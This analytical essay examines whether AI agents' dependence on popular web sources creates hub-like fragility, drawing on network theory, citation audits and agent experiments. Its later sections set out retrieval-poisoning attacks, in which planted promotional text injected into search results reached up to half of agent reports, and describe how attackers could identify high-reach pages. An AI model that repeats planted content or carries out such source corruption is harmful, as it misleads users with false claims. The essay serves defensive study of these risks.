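Now suppose that a fraction f of the nodes fails at random. Each surviving node keeps each of its links with probability 1 − f, and κ falls to κ(1 − f) + f. Setting this equal to 2 gives the threshold:

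f_c = 1 − 1 ÷ (κ − 1)

For a random network with a mean degree of 4, ⟨k²⟩ is 4² + 4 = 20. That makes κ = 5 and f_c = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, so random failures have to remove three-quarters of the nodes to fragment the network. The general formula for such networks, which *Network resilience* (2020) also gives, is f_c = 1 − 1/⟨k⟩. Albert and colleagues reported a threshold of about 0.28 for their random network, which had the same mean degree. That is well below the 0.75 the formula gives for random removal, and it makes the random network look much more fragile than it should.

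Heavy tails push the threshold f_c towards 1 because a few very large degrees dominate ⟨k²⟩, the mean of the squared degrees. If γ is below 3, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows, and so does κ. For the Internet, Cohen and colleagues took γ to be about 2.5 and estimated that κ grows roughly as the cube root of the number of nodes. With a million nodes, κ is about 100 and f_c is about 0.99. Random failures mostly remove nodes with one or two links, and enough hubs survive to connect the rest.

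### Why an attack breaks such a network early

*Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (2001) analyses two effects of an attacker removing the most connected nodes. The highest remaining degree drops, which lowers κ, and the remaining nodes lose their links to the removed hubs, as if those links had been deleted at random. For γ = 2.5 and a minimum degree of 1, the paper's equations predict that the network breaks apart when about 5.6% of nodes are removed. By then the attacker has removed every node with about seven links or more, and the remaining nodes have lost 38% of their links. The network works badly even before it breaks apart, because near the threshold the average path grows with the square root of the number of nodes in the largest component, whereas in an intact network it grows only with the logarithm.

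However, hubs alone do not make a network fragile. The same formulas apply to two large, randomly wired networks, each with a mean degree of 4 and with hubs as 1% of its nodes.

| Links per ordinary node | Links per hub | κ | Threshold for random failures | After an attacker removes all the hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103 | about 29 | 0.96 | 96% of the remaining nodes stay connected |
| 2 | 202 | 103 | 0.99 | the network falls apart |

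Both networks stay connected after almost any random failure, but removing the hubs breaks up the one whose ordinary nodes have two links each. Half of all links in that network lead to hubs, and only short chains remain without them. In the network whose ordinary nodes have three links each, about a quarter of all links lead to hubs, and the ordinary nodes have enough links among themselves to stay connected.

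Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume (2009), in *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks*, reached a similar conclusion from proofs, simulations and eight real networks. They attribute the fragility less to the hubs than to the large number of nodes with few links. They accept the basic result but consider it much less striking than people generally think. A random network also breaks sooner under attack than under random failure. With a mean degree of 4, its threshold under the condition on κ is about 0.36 for attacks, compared with 0.75 for random failures. Scale-free networks show the same kind of contrast, but a larger one.

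Magnien and colleagues also measured attacks by the fraction of links they removed. Removing a hub deletes hundreds of links at once, and by this measure scale-free networks were no more fragile than random ones. Targeting hubs also made less difference in dense networks. In a network of film actors with an average of 77 links each, and in a file-sharing network with an average of 219, attacks did only slightly more damage than random failures.

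### The objection from the real Internet

The claim may be wrong about its best-known example, the physical structure of the Internet. In *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) built small model networks of routers, the machines that pass data along, all with the same list of degrees. In one network, the most connected routers sat in the middle and held the network together. Another imitated Abilene, the backbone of a US academic network. Its core routers had only a few fast links, and its hubs sat at the edge, where each connected many users with slow connections.

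Engineers have good reasons to build networks with hubs at the edge. A router can process only so much data, so it can serve many slow connections or a few fast ones. Long-distance links are also expensive, which encourages operators to combine traffic onto a few of them. The model with hubs at the edge could carry more than 100 times as much traffic as the one with hubs in the middle.

Doyle and colleagues then deleted up to about a fifth of the routers, starting with those whose loss did the most harm, and let the remaining traffic find new routes. The network with central hubs was fragile, as Albert and colleagues would have predicted, but the Abilene-like network was not, because losing one of its hubs cut off only that hub's own users.

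The objection also exposes a weakness in the formulas, which assume that networks with a given list of degrees are wired at random. To show how unusual real designs can be, Doyle and colleagues multiplied the degrees at the two ends of each link, added up the products, and divided the sum by its largest possible value. The score is high when hubs link to other hubs. It was 1 for the network with central hubs, 0.61 for a typical randomly grown network and 0.34 for the Abilene-like one. Random wiring almost never produces a score as low as 0.34, so a theory of typical random networks does not cover such designs. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology*, which simulated attacks on three maps of autonomous systems, also found that the degree distribution alone did not determine robustness.

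A router has to trade speed against number of connections, but this limit does not apply directly to the links between autonomous systems, which Albert and colleagues mapped. It applies even less to the web, whose designers, as Doyle and colleagues point out, left the links between documents almost completely unconstrained. It also does not limit how many answers can use one Wikipedia article. The network of sources that a population of AIs depends on could therefore have central hubs even if the router network does not.

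The more general part of the objection still holds. The citation audits in the previous section count how often systems use each source, which is its degree, but they don't show whether the answers that use Wikipedia also have good alternatives to it.

### Power laws and mere inequality

Researchers also dispute how many real networks are scale-free. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) tested nearly 1,000 social, biological, technological, transport and information networks. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the degrees follow a bell curve, fitted most of them at least as well as a power law.

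In a 2018 preprint, Broido and Clauset tested 927 network data sets for scale-free structure. They graded the evidence because earlier researchers had used the term "scale-free" loosely. The strongest grade requires that a power law be statistically plausible, with an exponent between 2 and 3 and more than 50 nodes in the tail, and that alternative distributions almost never fit better. Only 4% of the data sets met this standard, while 52% showed the weakest possible evidence.

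Critics objected to the definition. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, require the distribution to follow a power law only in its tail. They estimate that scale-free networks are not nearly so rare. *A Bayesian model for sparse graphs with flexible degree distribution* (2018) adds that a model can approach a power law as its network grows and still fail a strict test at any particular size. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, suggests that the topic need not be controversial if some of the terminology changes.

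Premise 2 does not depend on who is right, because the threshold depends only on κ, whether or not the degrees follow a power law. The example networks with two kinds of node had no power law and still survived the random loss of 96% or 99% of their nodes. A log-normal distribution can have the same effect. Its κ is the mean degree multiplied by e^(σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of degree. With a mean degree of 4 and σ = 1.5, κ is about 38 and the threshold is about 0.97. A power law with γ below 3 matters only for the claim that f_c reaches 1 in an infinitely large network.

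A network can therefore survive random failures if links are distributed very unequally among its nodes. It is fragile under attack only if most nodes also have few links other than those to hubs. That condition is doubtful for AI search, since ChatGPT's answers average about a dozen citations each. Deleting one popular site would leave most answers with other sources.

### Language models in a naming game

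In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested whether hubs also matter when the nodes are AI agents. They used the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. Two linked agents meet, each produces one of two words, and both gain if the words match. The agents have no incentive to make the whole population agree, but repeated meetings usually lead them to settle on one word. Passaro and colleagues ran the game with eleven pairs of words, such as "he" and "she" or "old" and "young".

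The simulated agents followed policies that an earlier study had extracted from four language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4), because asking a model for every move would have cost too much in populations of up to 100,000 agents. Each policy lists the probability that the model picks each word, given what happened in the agent's last five meetings. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025.

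For the attack, Passaro and colleagues started with 10,000 agents that already agreed on one word. They then made some of the agents "committed", meaning they always used the other word. They placed the committed agents at the nodes with the most links, the nodes with the fewest, or random nodes. They tested one network in which the number of links per node was highly unequal (γ = 2.5) and one in which it was nearly equal (γ = 5). The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that converts the population in at least half of 200 runs.

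| Position of the committed agents | Median critical mass, unequal network | Median critical mass, nearly equal network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random nodes | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Nodes with the fewest links | 34.9% | 15.4% |

In the unequal network, an attacker needed about a sixth as many agents at the hubs as at random positions. The table also resembles the classical result. Converting the unequal network took more committed agents than converting the nearly equal one when those agents were placed at random, but fewer when they were placed at the hubs. Part of that difference may be due to the unequal network having more links per agent (8.6 against 4.8).

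Hubs have this power mainly because they take part in more meetings. In the main version of the game, the simulation picks a link at random for each meeting, so an agent's share of meetings is proportional to its number of links. In the unequal network, the best-connected 2.5% of agents average 54.8 links each, so they fill about 16% of all places in meetings. A random 16% of agents also fills about 16% of the places, and the 35% with the fewest links fill about 17%. In the nearly equal network, the figure is about 13% both for random agents and for those with the fewest links. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from different models and word pairs, but they suggest that an attacker needs about the same share of meetings wherever the committed agents are in the network.

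This agrees with what Magnien and colleagues found when they counted links instead of nodes. It also matches another finding from Passaro and colleagues, that hubs reached a high rate of successful meetings slightly earlier than other agents, and that this lead stayed about the same when the simulation constantly reshuffled everyone's partners. If share of meetings is what matters, targeting a hub helps an attacker only when taking it over requires fewer resources than taking over the many ordinary nodes that would give the same reach. Premise 5 is that sources meet this condition, and a later section examines that premise.

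#### Differences between the models

For the attacker, hubs were always at least as good a position as random nodes, and random nodes were at least as good as the least connected ones, whichever model supplied the policy. The critical mass varied widely. For hubs in the unequal network, the mean was 9.0%, more than three times the median. In 27 cases across the unequal and nearly equal networks, the attacker needed at least 95% of the population. In seven of these, all with committed agents at the least connected nodes, the convention changed only when every agent was committed.

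Llama was the main exception. In six of nine word pairs, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 overturned agreement on the word it favoured less, so their position in the network could make little difference. In two other pairs, "her"/"his" and "short"/"tall", agreement on one of the words collapsed without any attacker.

Whether a network makes a population easier to convert also varied by model. Passaro and colleagues placed committed agents at random and compared networks with populations in which any two agents could meet. For Phi-4's favoured words, the median critical mass was 28.8% when everyone could meet and 12.8% when each agent had four fixed partners. GPT-4o's agents showed a weaker form of the same pattern, and QwQ's showed it only for less favoured words. Llama's favoured words showed the opposite pattern, with a median of 23.7% when everyone could meet and 30.7% with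 four partners.

The naming game is also a very simple task, as Passaro and colleagues acknowledge. It has two words and no correct answer, and an agent gains only by matching its partner. An agent researching a drug's side effects has no such reason to copy others and can compare what it reads with other evidence. The experiment therefore shows that an agent's position in the network matters when agents are trying to agree, but it doesn't show that agents are vulnerable to hubs in general.

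### Removing agents from Moltbook

*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, by Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, studies Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write posts and comment on one another's. The data cover about 236,000 posts and 1.54 million comments from 39,924 accounts. The researchers drew a link from each commenter to the author of the post, so an agent's in-degree is the number of agents that commented on its posts, and its out-degree is the number of agents whose posts it commented on.

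The network was extremely unequal. The median agent had written one comment, while the most active had written more than 120,000, about 8% of the total. Sodano and colleagues removed agents either at random, by in-degree or by out-degree, and measured the giant component as a share of its original size. Because the degrees did not fit a strict power law, the experiment also tested whether strong inequality is enough to make a network depend on its hubs.

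| Order of removal | 1% of agents removed | 5% removed | 10% removed | 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Highest in-degree first | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Highest out-degree first | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Removing agents at random disconnected few of those that remained. After 20% were removed, the giant component still contained 78% of the original network, close to the maximum possible of about 80%. Both kinds of targeted removal did more harm, especially removing the agents that commented most widely. Removing the top 1% of these agents cut off a quarter of the network, whereas removing the 1% that received comments from the most agents had hardly any effect.

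A likely reason is that many agents attracted few comments and wrote few. If an agent's only comment comes from a very active commenter, removing that commenter isolates the agent. This would be another case of nodes with few links making a network fragile. Removing an author with hundreds of commenters does less damage, because most of those commenters also write to other agents.

An agent that comments on a post has presumably read it, so the author of a much-discussed post resembles a heavily used source, and an agent that comments often resembles a heavy reader. Removing the source-like hubs did far less damage than removing the reader-like ones, at least until the attacker had removed several per cent of the agents. The comparison is imperfect because a comment also carries information back to the author and to anyone else who reads the thread.

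The analysis probably overstates how far information could travel on Moltbook in the first place. Sodano and colleagues ignored the direction of links when they removed agents. With direction ignored, 99.9% of agents belonged to one connected component. When they took direction into account, only 33.5% belonged to the largest group in which every agent had a path to every other. They also measured only connections, not the spread of a false claim from one agent to the next.

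In both tests the hubs are agents, and the links are meetings or comments between them. Neither test includes web pages that many agents read separately. Sodano and colleagues deleted the hubs, while Passaro and colleagues left them in place with a fixed message, which is closer to what happens when someone poisons a page. A direct test of premise 2 for sources would need a map of which answers depend on which pages, and none of the audits so far provides one for a large population of agents.

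## Losing a source and having it corrupted are different failures

Premise 3 is that agents' dependence on sources resembles a hub-dominated network in the respects that matter. The network of agents and the sources they retrieve is bipartite, meaning that every link joins an agent to a source.

The hub theorems are about whether nodes stay connected. That matters on the Internet because messages travel from node to node, but agents do not send each other messages through the sources they read. Suppose half the agents answer medical questions from health sites, the other half answer film questions from film sites, and Wikipedia is the only source both halves use. Losing Wikipedia splits the network in two, but every agent still has its specialist sites. If someone plants a false claim on Wikipedia, every link stays in place, but agents in both halves may repeat the claim.

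A source is removed when it becomes unavailable or agents stop using it. It is corrupted when it carries false or planted content and agents keep using it. The hub theorems model removal, but the attack in premise 4 is corruption.

### When a popular source disappears

An agent that loses one source can usually find another. Search systems return more candidates than a model reads, so if one page is unavailable, the model can read the next. Even without replacements, most answers would keep some of their sources. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, the twenty most cited sites received 70.8% of citations on Wenxin, the most concentrated platform. If each answer had ten citations, drawn independently, deleting all twenty sites would leave 0.708¹⁰, or about 3%, of answers with no source. On DeepSeek, where the top-20 share was 20.5%, almost no answer would lose all its sources. These shares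 would be higher if the citations within an answer cluster on a few sites.

The drop in Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations comes closest to a real test. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* reports figures from Promptwatch, a firm that tracks AI answers for marketers. Reddit's average share of ChatGPT's search citations fell by 86%, from 3.83% between July 18 and August 7, 2026, to 0.52% between August 14 and 17. Over the same period, Reddit's citations fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in its AI Mode.

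These figures are shares of citations, although Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Backing Away From Reddit as Reddit Tries to Become OpenAI?* treats them as shares of answers. If ChatGPT gives about a dozen citations per answer, as Liu and colleagues found in March, it went from citing Reddit roughly once every two answers to once every fifteen.

Promptwatch calls the size of the fall provisional because it cannot rule out a fault in its data collection. Willison points out that Promptwatch's figures also cover only the prompts it tracks automatically. Other trackers start from very different baselines. 97th Floor's *ChatGPT's Reddit Citations Just Fell 86%. Here's Why You Shouldn't Panic* (2026) notes that Ahrefs, a search-data company, put Reddit's share before the fall at 16.7%, more than four times Promptwatch's figure.

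#### The unexplained cause

Nobody outside OpenAI knows why ChatGPT cited Reddit less, and OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions. The usual explanation is a change in how ChatGPT searches. According to Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained*, the share of background queries that ChatGPT restricted to one site rose from 0.37% to 16.8% on August 8. A query restricted to another site cannot return Reddit pages.

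The timing fits only part of the fall. Reddit's share fell from nearly 4% to about 2.5% on August 8, but the steeper drop came six days later, when the share of single-site queries was stable. Willison looked for a new instruction against Reddit in ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions OpenAI gives the model. He found none, though OpenAI tries to keep that prompt hidden. The change may also have begun in a search index. *ChatGPT searched one subreddit by name* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a practitioner's finding that Bing had stopped ranking Reddit for ordinary commercial queries.

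An earlier fall in Reddit citations, in September 2025, is no better understood. Klonick and DiResta report a drop from roughly 10% of citations to 2%, while On-Page.ai's *Reddit lost 86% of its ChatGPT citations. Here's who actually took them* (2026) reports one from 29.2% to 5.3%. The analytics firm Profound found a slight decline, from 1.8% in June to 1.2% in October, according to Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025). Semrush, another marketing-data company, counted the share of answers that cited Reddit, which fell from nearly 60% to about 10%, according to Stan Ventures.

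One theory is that a change at Google caused the dip in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit. Around September 10, 2025, Google removed a setting that let data firms collect 100 search results at once, and OpenAI reportedly bought results from such firms. G2's *Decoding Google's Role in Reddit’s Recent ChatGPT Citation Dip* (2025) reports that Reddit ranks below the top 20 for 57.8% of the search terms on which it appears, so firms that could collect only the first results would miss many of its threads.

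Semrush's data suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Wikipedia usually ranks near the top of Google's results, so it should have lost little from the change, yet the share of answers citing it fell from above 55% to under 20%. Profound's data conflict with Semrush's, showing Wikipedia rising as Reddit fell.

#### What took Reddit's place

That conflict makes it unclear which sites replaced Reddit in 2025, and the evidence for 2026 is no better. By August 19, Promptwatch had not published which sites gained. On-Page.ai cites a comparison by one marketer, Ira Bodnar, in which help centres and product documentation rose from 2% of ChatGPT's citations to 32%. But Bodnar compared two versions of the model, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than the weeks before and after Reddit's fall, and nobody had independently checked the result.

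The trackers counted citations but did not grade answers, so their data cannot show whether ChatGPT's answers got better or worse. A company's help page may well explain how to cancel a subscription better than a forum thread, but it is a poor replacement for customers' opinions of the company.

Substitution is also harder on subjects that only one community discusses. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name*, recorded ChatGPT's network traffic while it answered a question about selling on Whatnot, a live-selling marketplace. ChatGPT searched one Reddit community by name, and six of the answer's eight citations were to threads from that community. According to On-Page.ai, the marketing company Conductor found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Reddit's share of AI citations halved, but the share of answers that cited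 only Reddit rose by 31%.

A model can also fall back on what it learned in training. In Mohanadasan's *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model* (2026), brands that ChatGPT had already named in its first search query appeared in 68.9% of final answers, compared with 2.1% for brands it found only in the search results. This suggests that many of its recommendations would survive the loss of any particular page, though its training data may have included old Reddit threads.

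#### Whether ChatGPT stopped reading Reddit

The fall in citations may not mean that Reddit was removed as a source. In another of Mohanadasan's recordings, which Fernandez describes, ChatGPT fetched 221 pages to answer a question about customer-support software. Of these, 84 came from Reddit, but none of the answer's 11 citations were to Reddit. These recordings are single conversations on one person's account, but Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Often Retrieves But Rarely Cites Reddit Pages, Data Shows* describes a similar result from a much larger Ahrefs analysis of 1.4 million prompts to GPT-5.2, an earlier model. ChatGPT cited about half of all the pages it retrieved, but only 1.93% of those from a dedicated Reddit feed, which is separate from its general web search.

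If ChatGPT went on reading Reddit after August 14, text planted there could still affect its answers, and users would be less able to trace a false claim to its source. The episode shows that a heavily used source can disappear from the citations within days while the system keeps working, but it is weaker evidence that the system can work without that source.

Such shifts also affect sources other than Reddit. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by up to 90% while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable.

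### When a shared search index fails

A search index is much harder to replace when it fails, because an agent finds all its pages through the index. On May 23, 2024, Microsoft's Bing began failing at about 1:30 a.m. US Eastern time. Schwartz's *Bing Search back online after 5-hour outage* lists Copilot, ChatGPT's internet search, DuckDuckGo and Ecosia among the services that failed with it. SiliconANGLE's *Global outages hit Microsoft Bing, DuckDuckGo, ChatGPT Search and Copilot* (2024) confirms the first three and reports that users received error messages. Bing was working again for Schwartz by 6:15 a.m., but at noon Microsoft still described Copilot's recovery as partial.

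The web pages were still online that morning, but the services failed together because they depended on one company's system to find those pages. If a service has only one index, that index reaches 100% of the answers that use search, far more than any site in the citation audits.

A Bing outage would probably disrupt ChatGPT less now, since Peec reports that ChatGPT uses OpenAI's own index and at least eight outside providers. However, a company's own search system is another shared point of failure. OpenAI's *Partial Search Outage for ChatGPT Users* (2025) records about six hours of errors and delays on August 11, 2025, which affected both ChatGPT and the search tool that OpenAI sells to developers. Microsoft retired its Bing Search APIs, which other companies' software used to query Bing, on the same day. OpenAI published no cause, so the timing may be a coincidence.

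That retirement also shows how slowly a developer replaces an index. Microsoft's notice, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Search APIs To Retire August 11, 2025*, suggested that customers move to Grounding with Bing Search, a newer Microsoft product. They had 90 days to switch, and the new product cost 40% to 483% more, according to PPC Land. Although an agent can replace a missing page within a single search, its developer has to arrange a second index in advance.

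The comparison to hubs therefore fits the loss of a source best when that source is an index, because many services can depend on one index and have no alternative ready.

### When a source stays in use but its content goes bad

A source can become unreliable without an attacker. Grokipedia is an AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. In late August 2026, Klonick and DiResta reported that it appeared not to have updated any article since April 24. Its software once took a median of about three minutes to accept or reject a suggested edit. An analysis of more than 34,000 pages found that the software had not accepted or rejected any for over three months, and more than 13,000 were waiting. According to Grokipedia, SpaceX had not yet gone public, although it had by then.

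AI systems kept using the site. Klonick and DiResta quote an estimate of about 356,000 AI citations of Grokipedia pages, most of them from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Many of those citations may be harmless, because an article on a medieval battle, for example, does not go out of date in four months. The estimate therefore indicates how widely AI systems use Grokipedia, but not how often they repeat outdated information.

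If Grokipedia had gone offline in April, agents would have turned to other sites and its outdated articles would have misled nobody. Removing a corrupted source fixes the problem, but someone has to notice it first. Users noticed the Bing outage at once because they saw error messages, but an outdated article looks the same as a current one, especially to someone who reads only the AI's summary of it.

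#### Reach and uptake

The share of answers that a corrupted source affects is the source's reach multiplied by its uptake, the chance that an agent repeats the false claim after retrieving the source. A researcher has to subtract any answers that would have contained the claim anyway.

Suppose there are 1,000 sources and each answer draws on ten of them, so the average reach is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. Suppose also that the most used source has a reach of 40% and that uptake is 0.5 for every source.

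- Corrupting a source chosen at random affects an average of 1% × 0.5 = 0.5% of answers.
- Corrupting the most used source affects 40% × 0.5 = 20% of answers.

The targeted attack has 40 times the effect. This ratio doesn't depend on how likely agents are to repeat a source's claims, as long as that likelihood is the same for both sources. If agents were half as likely to repeat claims from the popular source, the ratio would be 20.

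The ratio is a poor measure of fragility. Adding 1,000 sources that agents almost never retrieve would halve the average reach and double the ratio to 80, but the attacker would still affect 20% of answers. The Gini index has a similar problem, as the worked example of citation shares showed. The effect on users depends on the product of reach and uptake for the sources that an attacker can change.

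An attacker without a map of the network can still find heavily used sources more often than chance by asking one question and picking one of the retrieved sources at random, because those sources appear in more answers. The average reach of a source picked this way is the sum of the squared reaches divided by the sum of the reaches, which is the ratio κ from network theory expressed as a share of all answers. If the other 999 sources in the example have equal reach, this average is about 2.5%, compared with 1% for a source picked at random from the full list. If the attacker can see what the agents retrieved, asking 30 questions and counting which sources recur would almost certainly identify the one with 40% reach.

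### Why damage grows steadily, and when a threshold returns

In this model, the affected share of answers rises in proportion to both reach and uptake. Reach also limits the damage, because an agent that never retrieves the corrupted source is unaffected. By contrast, removing a central hub from a communications network can cut off nodes that had no direct link to it. Agents that never retrieve the corrupted source would lose their protection if agents used one another's published answers as sources, because a false claim could then spread from agent to agent.

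Corrupting several sources does not produce a sudden collapse either. Each extra corrupted source raises the share of agents repeating the false claim by at most its reach times its uptake, and by less when some of its readers already repeat the claim. The table compares removing and corrupting randomly chosen sources from the 1,000, again with ten sources per answer. All the corrupted sources contain the same false claim. In the first corruption case, each corrupted source an agent reads has an independent 50% chance of getting the claim into the answer. In the second, agents repeat the claim only if at least six of their ten sources contain it.

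| Share of sources that fail | Sources removed: answers with no source left | Sources corrupted: answers repeating the claim, any source can suffice | Sources corrupted: answers repeating the claim, majority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 0% | 4.9% | almost 0% |
| 10% | almost 0% | 40% | 0.01% |
| 30% | almost 0% | 80% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 94% | 38% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 99% | 85% |
| 90% | 35% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

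When a single source can be enough to settle an answer, the damage begins with the first corrupted source and rises most steeply at the start. When agents follow the majority, a little corruption does almost no damage, but the damage rises quickly once about half the sources are corrupted. This rise is steeper when agents read more sources. With 100 sources per answer, 40% corruption would affect about 2% of answers and 60% corruption would affect 97%.

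Under the majority rule, a population's resistance to targeted attack again depends on how concentrated its citations are. Suppose an attacker corrupted the twenty most cited sites on a platform, and each answer drew ten citations independently. About 86% of answers would have a corrupted majority on Wenxin, where those sites supply 70.8% of citations, compared with under 1% on DeepSeek. No ordinary attacker could corrupt twenty entire sites, but the calculation shows that something like the hub result can return when agents weigh their sources against each other.

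The majority rule fully protects against the corruption of one source, even one with 40% reach, as long as the other sources are independent. If five of an answer's ten sources copied their facts from the corrupted one, the false claim would have six votes and the agent would accept it. Real agents follow neither rule exactly, so the next section describes experiments that measure how often they repeat a planted claim.

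### Pollinators, plants and what remains of the comparison

Ecologists have also studied removal in bipartite networks. In *Tolerance of pollination networks to species extinctions* (2004), Memmott, Waser and Price simulated the extinction of pollinators in two large networks of plants and the animals that visit their flowers. They treated a plant as extinct once it had lost all its pollinators, and counted the plants that survived. The number of surviving plants is a better guide to agents than the size of the giant component, because it depends on whether each plant still has what it needs.

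Memmott and colleagues simulated removing pollinators at random, from least to most connected, and from most to least connected. Plant species disappeared fastest when the most connected pollinators went first, but even then the decline was no worse than linear. Memmott and colleagues attribute this tolerance to most plants having several pollinators, and to a nested pattern in which plants with few pollinators tend to rely on those that visit many plants. Agents should tolerate removal even better because they can switch to new sources, while the simulated plants could not switch to new pollinators. The exception is subjects such as selling on Whatnot, where one community holds most of the useful information.

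Drawing on more sources protects an agent against losing one of them, but when a single bad source can corrupt an answer, it also raises the risk of corruption. Similarly, a plant with many pollinators can better withstand losing one, but is more likely to be visited by one carrying disease. If 1% of sources are corrupted and uptake (the chance that a corrupted source affects an answer that draws on it) is 0.5, doubling the number of sources per answer from ten to twenty raises the share of answers affected from 4.9% to 9.5%. Uptake might fall as an agent reads more, which would offset some of the increase.

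Premise 3 therefore holds only in part. The theorems about networks breaking apart do not apply to agents and the pages they read, and a population of agents has no general tipping point at which corrupting one more source makes it collapse. The contrast between random and targeted damage still applies, because it requires only that some sources have far more reach than others. Tests that corrupt sources at random can therefore miss the most damaging attacks. In the example with 1,000 sources, an operator who corrupted 20 at random, one at a time, would have only a 2% chance of including the source with 40% reach. Otherwise, the test would show each corrupted source affecting about half a per cent of answers, and the operator would miss an attack that could affect 20%.

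## What planted content on heavily used pages has achieved

Premise 4 is that corrupting a heavily used source changes many answers. That depends on how often agents find the planted content and how readily they believe it. Most experiments measure only the second, because the researchers put a false document among the agent's search results every time. To learn whether heavy use helps an attacker, researchers have to let the agent run its own searches and see how often it finds the planted text. Two groups have done this, one by simulating edits to existing pages and the other by publishing new articles on real websites.

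### Pages that research agents keep retrieving

Zhang and colleagues simulated the edits, using 176 questions in 11 clusters. Each cluster contained one to three starting questions and ten rewordings of each. Subjects included antivirus software, dating apps, cryptocurrency, restaurants in Austin and ways to cancel an internet contract. They chose subjects on which people value other users' advice and on which manipulation could be profitable. Because these subjects favour an attacker, the results are not representative of web searches in general.

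Three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, answered the questions. All three received Google results through the same provider and wrote with GPT-4o-mini. Zhang and colleagues first recorded what the agents retrieved without interference, to find user-generated pages with high recurrence, meaning pages that an agent retrieved for a large fraction of the questions in a cluster.

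| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved per question | 12.5 | 28.4 | 5.9 |
| Share of retrieved pages that were user-generated | 16.7% | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| User-generated pages retrieved for at least two questions in a cluster | 54 | 163 | 40 |
| Clusters with at least one such page | 10 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Most questions for which the agent retrieved the same page | 13 | 16 | 11 |

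OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a cluster about two vacuum cleaners, which gives that video a recurrence of 1. The other clusters had 11, 22 or 33 questions. The recurrence of the most frequent page was between 0.39 and 0.59 for Co-STORM and between 0.48 and 0.73 for STORM. Recurring pages were unevenly spread across subjects. Of STORM's 163 recurring pages, 84 came from the two clusters about cancelling a service and one came from the cluster about weight-loss supplements.

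The agents also shared many of these pages. Of the 54 that recurred for Co-STORM, 37 also recurred for STORM, as did 23 of OmniThink's 40. The Jaccard overlaps are low (0.204 and 0.125) mainly because STORM's list is much longer. The citation audits found that competing products cited almost none of the same pages for the same question, so this is the clearest evidence yet of different agents converging on the same pages. However, these three agents shared a search provider and a language model, which commercial rivals often do not.

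### How often the planted text reached the reports

Zhang and colleagues carried out the attack without changing any real website, by placing their own software between the agents and the search provider. Whenever a search returned a chosen page, the software added a short passage promoting an invented product, service or business. Otherwise, it left the results unchanged.

They call the share of runs in which an agent received the altered text the exposure rate. It is the page's reach within a cluster. A mention is a report that names the invented product. No report did so without exposure, so the two rates multiply exactly as in the formula for reach and uptake. For Co-STORM, with one altered page per cluster:

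60.6% exposure × 50.6% mentions after exposure ≈ 30.7% of reports

The other agents gave a similar picture.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altered page: exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| One altered page: mentions after exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| One altered page: mentions in all reports | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Three altered pages: mentions in all reports | 40.9% | 45.8% | 32.8% |
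| A whole online community altered: mentions in all reports | 40.7% | 51.4% | 20.0% |

Co-STORM was the most likely to repeat the planted text after retrieving it, because it stores every search snippet it receives. It cited the altered page in every run that retrieved it. OmniThink passes on only the passages most similar to the section it is writing, which filtered out some of the planted text. STORM was slightly less likely than Co-STORM to repeat the text after retrieving it, but it named the invented product most often overall because it retrieved more than twice as many pages per question and so found the altered page more often.

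In the main test, the agents saw only the snippets that accompany search results. Zhang and colleagues then gave them full Reddit threads, in which the planted text made up less than 4% of all the text they retrieved. Uptake hardly changed for Co-STORM (52.5%) and fell moderately for STORM (40.6%) and OmniThink (29.7%), so surrounding a false claim with much more genuine discussion gave little protection.

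#### Whether exposure was the bottleneck

Zhang and colleagues conclude that exposure, not what the agent does with the text afterwards, limited the attack. That is right for citations, since Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it retrieved it. It is less clearly right for mentions. Within these clusters, Co-STORM's failure to repeat the text limited mentions at least as much as its failure to retrieve the page. Mentions would have risen from 30.7% to 50.6% of reports if Co-STORM had retrieved the page in every run, and to 60.6% if it had instead repeated the text every time it retrieved the page.

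Exposure matters more when comparing subjects. In the two clusters on supplements, for muscle building and for weight loss, Co-STORM and STORM never retrieved the altered page, and OmniThink never named the invented product. Few user-generated pages recurred there, so an attacker had no good page to alter. The averages in the table probably leave these clusters out. STORM's percentages match 109 exposed runs and 53 mentions out of 143, the number of questions in the other nine clusters. Over all 176 questions, 53 mentions would be 30% instead of 37.1%.

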